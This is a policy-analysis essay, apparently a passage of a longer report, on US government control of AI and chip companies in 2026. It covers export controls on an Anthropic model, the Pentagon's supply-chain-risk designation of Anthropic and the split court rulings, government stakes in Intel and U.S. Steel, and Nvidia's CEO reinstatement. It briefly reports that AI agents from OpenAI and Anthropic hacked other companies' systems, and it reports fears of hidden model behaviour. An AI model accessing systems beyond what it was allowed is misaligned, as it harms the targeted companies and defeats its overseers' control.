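Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to be the general approach to powerful models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until about 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to pick those partners with officials.

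The US threshold comes from classified tests, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations is public, so a company can work out for itself whether its model exceeds it.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is also narrower than it sounds. It provides only that the section on model releases does not authorise officials to create a mandatory licensing requirement. Commerce kept its existing powers under export law, so the June letter did not break the order's terms, although a company could fairly have read them as a promise not to require licences.

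Company lobbying seems to have had some influence over those terms. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final figure was 30 days.

OpenAI's customers came under review as well as Anthropic's. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few partners at first and told officials who they were. It did so at the government's request, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and called the limit a short-term step. Officials did not send OpenAI a letter or require a licence. For a few days, two of the leading American labs were releasing their newest models only to customers whose names officials had seen, Anthropic under a legal order and OpenAI by agreement.

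Kessler's testimony to Congress in July makes the agreement look less voluntary. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that labs which avoid the executive order's route now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. A lab can still decline early testing, but it might lose its foreign customers overnight if it does. This moves the arrangement from letting the government see models towards requiring its permission.

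Two further initiatives followed in the autumn, both looser than the June order. On 29 September President Trump and technology executives agreed on a voluntary White House accord, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the companies will work with independent auditors, who assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and will try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Because the standard is what the designers intended, the accord leaves companies to decide what their models are for.

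On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The announcement gave the Force no power to approve or block a model. None of its named leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter and runs CAISI.

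### An emergency recall or a hold over one company?

The June order has several features of a safety recall. Officials received a report of a defect, acted the same week, worked with the company on a repair and withdrew the order after 18 days. They did not tell Anthropic what to build or whom to hire, and its other models stayed on sale.

The letter did not fit the problem very well, though. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who could have kept using Fable 5 under the letter if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality. Export law covers only foreigners, and officials used the law they had. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) similarly suggests that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have had nothing to use except private letters to single companies.

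Critics suspect that the letter was punishment. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the administrative record for that designation "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities.

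The request to OpenAI weakens this suspicion, because it shows that officials were worried about more than one company's models. If Sacks is right, OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic refused one, which would explain why they were treated differently without any grudge. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether officials had first invited the developer to pause or repair the model voluntarily, and a documented answer would be better evidence than either side's account. The settlement also suggests that the motive wasn't revenge, since the three commitments Lutnick listed concern security risks, release standards and reports of malicious activity, and the Pentagon dispute was still in court months later. But the government had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American industry.

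The terms on which the order ended are better evidence of state control than the 18 days themselves. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so, offered no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the details of the commitments remain undisclosed. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff to work with government testers and set aside computing power for their research. When the controls ended, it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

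A regulator could have reached a similar result by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a temporary category in the export regulations, which BIS could use to control models above a stated technical threshold until it writes a permanent rule. Every developer would then know which models were covered. Anthropic has asked for something like this. It supports a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is set out in law and applies equally to all frontier labs. It objected to how officials used the power, so its complaint is not evidence that AI companies want the state to stay out.

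### The view from allied countries

The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost the model when everyone else did. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that access to the best models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a shift in Washington towards "ad hoc government control".

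Woodward and Rogoyski do not think most countries can respond by building their own frontier models. The cost of the leading models multiplies by two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for them. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. The last option is politically awkward because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

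In July the British institute and CAISI jointly tested how good that reserve would be. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attempted a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. On a separate test with 41 recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of them. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the versions that ordinary customers can use is probably smaller.

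These recommendations come from researchers, and a government can agree with them and still buy American. The next contracts allied governments sign would show more clearly how far they trust Washington, for example by whether they require a second supplier or a copy of the model that runs on the government's own machines. A promise of access from Washington would cost them much less than either, but they would be relying on American officials to keep it in the next emergency.

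## Can an AI company refuse the military?

American companies can usually decline to work for the armed forces and lose only the contract, as Boeing and Northrop Grumman did when they stayed out of large weapons competitions. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without two restrictions, and the government imposed penalties that went well beyond ending the contract. By the autumn, two federal courts had reached opposite results on those penalties.

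### How the contract broke down

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025, and cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists these facts as undisputed.

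In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

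Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Agencies can lawfully buy commercial data about Americans, for example, and a model could assemble it into profiles of millions of people. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

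On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

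Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

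The formal designations are dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each measure barred

| Measure | Legal basis | What it barred | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | None cited | All federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Hegseth's post | None, as the government later conceded | Military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, August) |
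| First designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Second designation | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for it | Upheld (D.C. Circuit, September) |

Congress passed the first statute in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant flaws in military computer systems. The statute lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one that controls weapons. He must first decide that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. He cannot use the statute to stop a company from working with other agencies, or to stop contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work.

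In court, the government's lawyers interpreted this designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had in his post. They accepted that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. An aircraft maker could use Claude to design an airliner, for example, whereas under Hegseth's post it would have had to choose between Claude and its military contracts. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the lawyers also accepted that the designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon security system.

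The second statute is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it "rarely used". It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product, so the supplier need not be an adversary. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that companies challenge such a decision directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places on 9 March. It told the appeals court that it received the full determination only on 19 March (Anthropic, 2026).

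### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The government can use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first, and it can also use the act to make a company accept a defence order if the president finds the company capable of filling it. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

The Act is easiest to apply to a software company when computing power is short. Officials could then require Anthropic to answer the Pentagon's requests before a bank's. It is less clear whether they could also make it drop its two limits. On Claude Gov those limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so the government could argue that it was ordering a product the company already sold. But the Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic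 could answer that its limits were regular terms, since they had been in its Pentagon policy all along.

An order to train a new model, such as one built to choose targets by itself, would be harder to defend, because the same rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply. The government could point to 2020, when President Trump used the Act to order ventilators from General Motors. The company had never sold ventilators, but it was already preparing to make them. The Act also excludes employment contracts, so officials could not use it to stop researchers from resigning.

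Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has had to decide how far the Act reaches. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the threat undermined the designation, because the Act is for companies essential to national security and the designation is for companies that endanger it. Her point is good but inconclusive evidence about motive, because a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, as European governments found with Russian gas.

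### Two courts, two results

Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found first that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In his memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. But they also said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly alter its models regardless of the contract. Lin inferred that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company, so its refusal could not fully explain the government's actions.

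She also found that officials should have let Anthropic respond before designating it. Michael had written that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon installs it. Earlier notice would have let the company correct that mistake.

Lin also held that the 2010 statute is about covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but his letters to Congress did not discuss any alternatives. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

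The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

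On 25 September the court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" it might use the model's design to block tasks that officials consider authorised. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

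The difference in wording explains much of the split, since "any person" who might "manipulate" a product covers far more people than an "adversary" who might subvert one. The appeals court majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling's conclusions. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Hegseth had punished speech and denied Anthropic a fair process, while the appeals court rejected both claims about a second decision he made the same day in the same dispute.

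The majority's fear also mostly concerns future models. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it, so it could protect itself by declining an update. Katsas might reply that tests can miss hidden behaviour in opaque AI models, and that an army stuck with last year's model is at a disadvantage. But the first concern applies to every lab's models, not just Anthropic's, because all of them are opaque.

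### A dropped supplier or a punished one?

The government argues that a military cannot let a supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out. Michael said that Anthropic told officials at a meeting on 4 December that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects that Anthropic wanted to stay a critical supplier and keep control over lawful military uses.

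That argument justifies ending the contract, which Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do. It doesn't justify stopping an aircraft maker from using Claude for unrelated work, or the housing finance regulator from using it at all. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. But Anthropic made this estimate while seeking an injunction, and nobody can check it against events because Lin blocked the measures within a month.

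The government's first response was an attempt at state control, if the test is whether refusal brings a penalty beyond the lost business. Trump's threat of criminal consequences also meant that Anthropic could not simply stop supplying the agencies that were dropping it. The attempt mostly failed. The government appealed against the March injunction but did not ask for an emergency suspension. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency began using Mythos, Anthropic's new and most capable model. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, whose lawyers were calling Anthropic a security risk at the time.

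The D.C. Circuit's decision leaves a smaller penalty in place. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the penalty doesn't cover other agencies or the contractors' other work. Any large customer could demand nearly the same of its suppliers. The official label of security risk adds to the penalty, though, and may deter cautious customers who are free to use Claude.

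### What the other labs accepted

In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreements the same size as Anthropic's. After Hegseth's January order, any of them that signed a new contract presumably had to accept the "any lawful use" clause. xAI reportedly accepted it for classified work in the week of the ultimatum.

OpenAI also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but announced that the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. To enforce these limits, it relied largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, and on safety systems that it would run itself. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, but the two companies' limits do differ. The Pentagon could change a limit based on its own policy by changing that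 policy, whereas Anthropic's limits would have stayed until Anthropic agreed to lift them.

The demand looks like ordinary procurement, because officials made it of every supplier. The penalty is harder to classify, because no other lab is known to have refused and there is no case to compare it with. If OpenAI's safety systems do block some requests, OpenAI also builds restrictions into its product, which the D.C. Circuit majority treated as a risk. The Pentagon could answer that it agreed to OpenAI's safeguards and not to Anthropic's. On that view, a lab can limit what the military does with its model if the military consents, but may face a designation if it insists without consent.

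Many people in the industry opposed the designation. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity, and trade associations for technology companies and government contractors also filed in its support. The D.C. Circuit docket lists only one outside brief, Thayer's, as supporting the government. The associations opposed the designation even though Anthropic's rivals stood to gain its contracts, probably because they feared that officials could treat their own members the same way.

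### The decision that would tell most

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. An appeal against Lin's judgment would go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco, where the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit would have to decide whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech. It would have less to decide about contractors' other dealings, because the government has already conceded that no statute supported the part of Hegseth's post about them.

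The rehearing request matters more for other labs because the full court would decide whether openly refusing certain uses is enough to make a supplier a supply chain risk. If the court rehears the case and agrees with Henderson, the Pentagon could still drop such a supplier but would need evidence of something like sabotage to designate it a risk. If the judges agree with Katsas, officials could threaten any AI supplier with the label during contract talks. Full appeals courts turn down nearly all such requests, so a refusal would reveal much less about the judges' views, but it would leave the September ruling in force unless the Supreme Court took the case.

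## Is the American government becoming an owner and manager of AI companies?

The US government owned no part of Anthropic when it tried to force the company to change its terms. Since 2025, however, it has become a shareholder in several American companies, mostly in industries older than AI. Its role ranges from nearly passive investor to shareholder with a veto.

### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million new shares in the chipmaker Intel, a stake of about 10 percent. It paid $20.47 a share, using $8.9 billion in grants that the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid out. The grants came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories, and a related programme for secure military chips. The market price on the day of the agreement was $24.80, so the government's shares were worth about $10.7 billion.

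The stake in Intel is almost entirely passive. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and on most matters it must vote as the board recommends. An investment fund with 10 percent of a company would normally have more influence.

The exception is a warrant that lets the government buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its factory business falls below 51 percent. Intel could still sell its factories, but if it sold most of them when its shares were trading at $40, the government could buy about 240 million shares at half price, gaining $4.8 billion at the expense of the other shareholders.

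The legal basis for the government's stake in Intel is debatable. The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department make grants and loans and enter into "other transactions", but it doesn't expressly let the department take shares in the companies it subsidises. Intel was best placed to sue, but it had agreed to the deal and didn't want to challenge it. It warned its shareholders, however, that government ownership might hurt its sales abroad, which bring in about three quarters of its revenue.

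Two weeks before the deal, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately because of his investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House a few days later and kept his job. Trump later told reporters that Tan had walked in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion. If that is accurate, the president obtained the stake by threatening the chief executive's job, and the government's most forceful intervention in Intel came before it owned any of the company.

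The golden share in U.S. Steel works differently. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the company's $14.9 billion sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. Trump allowed the sale in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and issue one special share to the government. He could set those conditions under the law on foreign takeovers, which is part of the Defense Production Act.

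The government paid nothing for this share and receives no dividends from it. But Trump, or someone he designates, can use it to appoint a director, and U.S. Steel needs his consent to cut its promised investment, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production abroad or close certain plants. After his presidency these rights pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

Officials soon used the veto. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing slabs at its Granite City, Illinois, plant. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company the president would block the plan, and the company dropped it. The government had acquired the veto on security grounds, but officials used it to decide what a factory would make, apparently to protect jobs.

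### Should the public own part of the labs?

By June 2026, some senior administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about "partnerships" in which the government would acquire shares or receive some of the profits, according to *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an R Street Institute essay by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to give the government half of each large AI company. Thierer writes that AI companies themselves made some of the proposals for government ownership or partnership.

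In September an interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, whether the government should take stakes in the big AI companies. "I hope not," he replied, as BOL News reported. The accord Trump and technology executives reached later that month dealt with auditors rather than shares. In November Trump said he had considered a government stake in Nvidia but never raised it with the company, according to Basu's *Donald Trump Says He Struck a 'Deal' To Keep Jensen Huang*. The idea therefore seems not to have gone beyond talk.

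Supporters of public stakes make the economic argument that AI may do much of the work people are now paid for, shifting income from workers to shareholders, and that a public holding would return some of that income to everyone. If the government owned a tenth of Nvidia, for example, its share of the company's $65.3 billion profit in the quarter to October 2026 would have been about $6.5 billion, or roughly $19 for each American. The labs earn far less than Nvidia, so the return on a stake in them would depend mostly on future profits. Some supporters also want voting rights, because an owner can stop a company from releasing a dangerous product even where no law forbids it.

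Thierer would rather use broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone. A tax reaches all profitable companies, so officials don't have to pick the ones worth owning. He also argues that a government that co-owned AI systems would end up choosing which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop. This is a serious worry when the government's shares carry votes or vetoes, as Granite City shows, but less so when its holding is passive. Norway's state investment fund, for example, owns a little over 1 percent of Nvidia without choosing its chips. The greater risk with a passive holding is the one Zhang raised, that a government may hesitate to regulate a company it partly owns.

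Michael's own objection is that the companies are already among the largest in the world and that the government should not "get in the middle" of running them. He had nevertheless led the Pentagon's side of the Anthropic dispute. These positions are consistent if the government may make demands as a customer that it shouldn't make as an owner. An official's opposition to state ownership is therefore weak evidence of how much influence he wants over the companies.

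### Eleven days at Nvidia

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and ran it for 33 years. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that he was close to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to him, and that American officials had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that prosecutors are investigating over chip smuggling. China denies that she was a spy.

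On 8 November Huang told Nvidia's staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The same day, the board opened an inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, though it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). The independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and an outside law firm to conduct the inquiry.

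Nvidia's board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November. The company gave no reason in its filing or press release, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became chair.

Jones gave the reason on a call with investors on 17 November. Engadget's *NVIDIA's board chair says the company is not considering reinstating Jensen Huang* reported that Huang had disclosed behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct, and that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". The company had already hired a search firm to find a successor.

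On 22 November the directors voted unanimously to bring Huang back, and Nvidia announced it the next morning. Nvidia said the board was satisfied with Huang's candour after several meetings with him. It said the board had also "received input from senior levels of the United States government", which made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. The company did not name the officials or describe their advice.

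Trump was less reserved. "I spoke to them, let me put it that way," he told CNBC. "And I convinced them." TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return* quotes these remarks and cites a report by the news site Semafor that he had joined the board's meeting by phone. Trump would not confirm that, saying only that he was represented there. In the same interview he said the board had "decided to do what we wanted to do", according to Outlook India's *'He's A National Treasure'*.

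The most detailed account comes from Haberman, Swan and Barnes, in *Trump wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia*. After returning from China on Friday 20 November, Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board. Vance set about getting the directors an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. The directors would need both, and only the government could supply them.

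The officials responsible for security had a smaller part. DNA India's *Did Donald Trump's move to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*, citing CBS News, reports that the weekend talks did not include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office was examining the contacts between Jensen and Alice Huang. They also excluded the head of the CIA and Lutnick, whose department enforces the chip controls. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had voiced concerns about Huang's return. Trump told Haberman and colleagues that he had consulted Clayton and Attorney General Todd Blanche before recommending it. Both accounts could be accurate if he asked Clayton about the evidence and then left him out of the negotiations.

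The board's inquiry was still open, the FBI was looking into Alice Huang, and the Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed, the server maker Supermicro and Nvidia. California had served a subpoena on Nvidia three days before the vote. Trump announced that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang before most of the relevant investigations had finished. Any prosecutor who later found such evidence would have to publicly contradict the president to use it. Trump also said a pardon was "always an option", according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*.

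### Did the president choose Nvidia's chief executive?

There is a good case that the board would have reversed itself anyway. Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 25 percent in a week. Basu relays a CNBC report, based on people familiar with the directors' deliberations, that the slide and investors' unease about Kress's early appearances changed the directors' minds. Mint's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* reports that more than 198,000 people had signed an open letter asking for Huang's return, over 10,000 of whom said they worked at Nvidia. The shares were up 31.2 percent by early afternoon on the day of the announcement.

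That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The whole market was recovering from a sell-off, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was up 6.8 percent at noon, partly because of Nvidia itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Prawo z czasów zimnej wojny* reports that Nvidia's shares then fell 5.9 percent on Tuesday and another 5 percent on Wednesday. If they had risen 30 percent on Monday, they were still about 16 percent above the previous Friday's price.

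Investors also learned on the same morning that Huang was back and that the government did not consider him a threat. Some of the gain may have been relief about prosecutors and export licences, and a different chief executive with the same official backing might have lifted the price too. *Nvidia chair dismisses idea of rehiring Huang and vows fast search* (2026) reports that the shares had risen 4 percent in evening trading on 17 November after Jones ruled out rehiring Huang. But the company had also just published a strong sales forecast. The share price shows that investors liked the outcome, but it doesn't show what the board would have done without the president.

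It is also unclear how hard officials pushed. The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* cites an unnamed official who explained that the Act does not let the government appoint a chief executive, but that officials could use it to make Nvidia devote more of its production to military projects, which might reduce its profit. The Pentagon denies that the discussions took place. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not see the discussions as a threat, and nobody has established that anyone raised the idea with Nvidia.

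The directors could see how the government might hurt the company. Nvidia needs licences to sell its best chips to China, and several agencies were investigating it. The directors also knew what had happened to Anthropic in the spring. A request from the president under these conditions isn't an order, but refusing it looks riskier than refusing a large shareholder. Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, called the episode "the mark of crony capitalism" in the Korea Times article *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*.

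Officials had several possible motives, and rivalry with China explains only some of what they did. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'I made the deal'* quotes Trump as saying he could imagine China asking Huang to run Huawei. But the two cabinet members who had voiced concerns are among those most wary of China. Haberman and colleagues report that Trump had long privately linked Nvidia's health to the economy's, and that the falling stock market added to his wish to have Huang back. Trump also has a personal interest, since he owns between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia shares, according to disclosure filings.

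Huang may also have influenced the government. He publicly offered to return hours before the board ruled it out. The Free Press Journal's *'It's A Threat To Lose Him'* cites a Semafor report that the pitch to Trump and Vance presented him as a defender of open-source AI. On this view, a founder who had lost his board's support regained it with the president's help. This would be an unusual case of company influence, because he would have used the government against his own directors.

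In the earlier calculation, an official order to appoint a chief executive was 15 times as likely under state control as under ordinary regulation. The Nvidia case is weaker evidence of state control, because Huang was popular with investors and nobody has shown that there was an order. If the probability that a president would get a board to take back a popular founder is 0.3 under state control and 0.05 under ordinary regulation, the case would raise a 50 percent belief in state control to about 86 percent. But the event may be just as likely under company influence, in which case it would not help distinguish company influence from state control.

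A later disagreement would be more informative. If the board's inquiry found against Huang and the directors removed him over Trump's objections, it would be hard to argue that the president decides who runs Nvidia. If the inquiry found serious breaches and the directors kept him after another call from the White House, the case for state control would be much stronger.

| Company | What the government owns | What the shares allow | Pressure that needs no shares |
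|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10 percent, and a warrant for 5 percent more | Very little, since it usually votes with the board | The president's demand that the chief executive resign |
| U.S. Steel | One golden share | Vetoes over closures, relocation and investment cuts, and one director | Takeover review, which produced the share |
| Nvidia | Nothing | Nothing | Export licences, open investigations and the president's calls |
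| Anthropic | Nothing | Nothing | The supply-chain designation and export letters |

In these cases, as in the Chinese companies that Milhaupt and Zheng studied, ownership is a poor guide to control. The company in which the government owns the most stock has given it few formal powers, and the president's largest known role in choosing a chief executive was at a company in which the government owns no stock. Of the four companies, only U.S. Steel, which is not an AI company, gives officials a lasting legal right to overrule managers on particular business decisions.

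### Champions abroad

The federal government also promotes AI companies in foreign markets. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, and in March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages under it. Each group says which countries it wants to sell to and what federal help it needs, and the department chooses the priority packages with other agencies. Applying is voluntary, and applicants must still follow the export rules.

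Selected groups can get help from diplomats and public finance. The Export-Import Bank, for example, lends money to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans. In 2019 Congress told the bank to aim to reserve $27 billion, a fifth of its lending limit, for fields in which China competes, including AI. If a Kenyan telephone company were borrowing $400 million to buy an American data centre, a guarantee that cut its interest rate from 12 percent to 7 percent would save it $20 million in the first year and make the American suppliers more likely to win the order.

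Pax Silica, a group of countries that the United States launched in Washington in December 2025, has the broader aim of securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and chip machinery to computing power. Nine countries took part at the start, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and Singapore, and India and Sweden joined in early 2026. *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), from ECAEF, a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein, argues that the group makes access to AI conditional on political alignment and that a shared supply chain gives Washington leverage over members as well as outsiders.

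Membership has not guaranteed access so far. Singapore is a member, but the chip rule of November 2026 made it one of five countries where exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips. The June order against Anthropic cut off British and Japanese users along with everyone else. These cases support the essay's point about leverage over members, but they don't fit its claim that alignment brings access.

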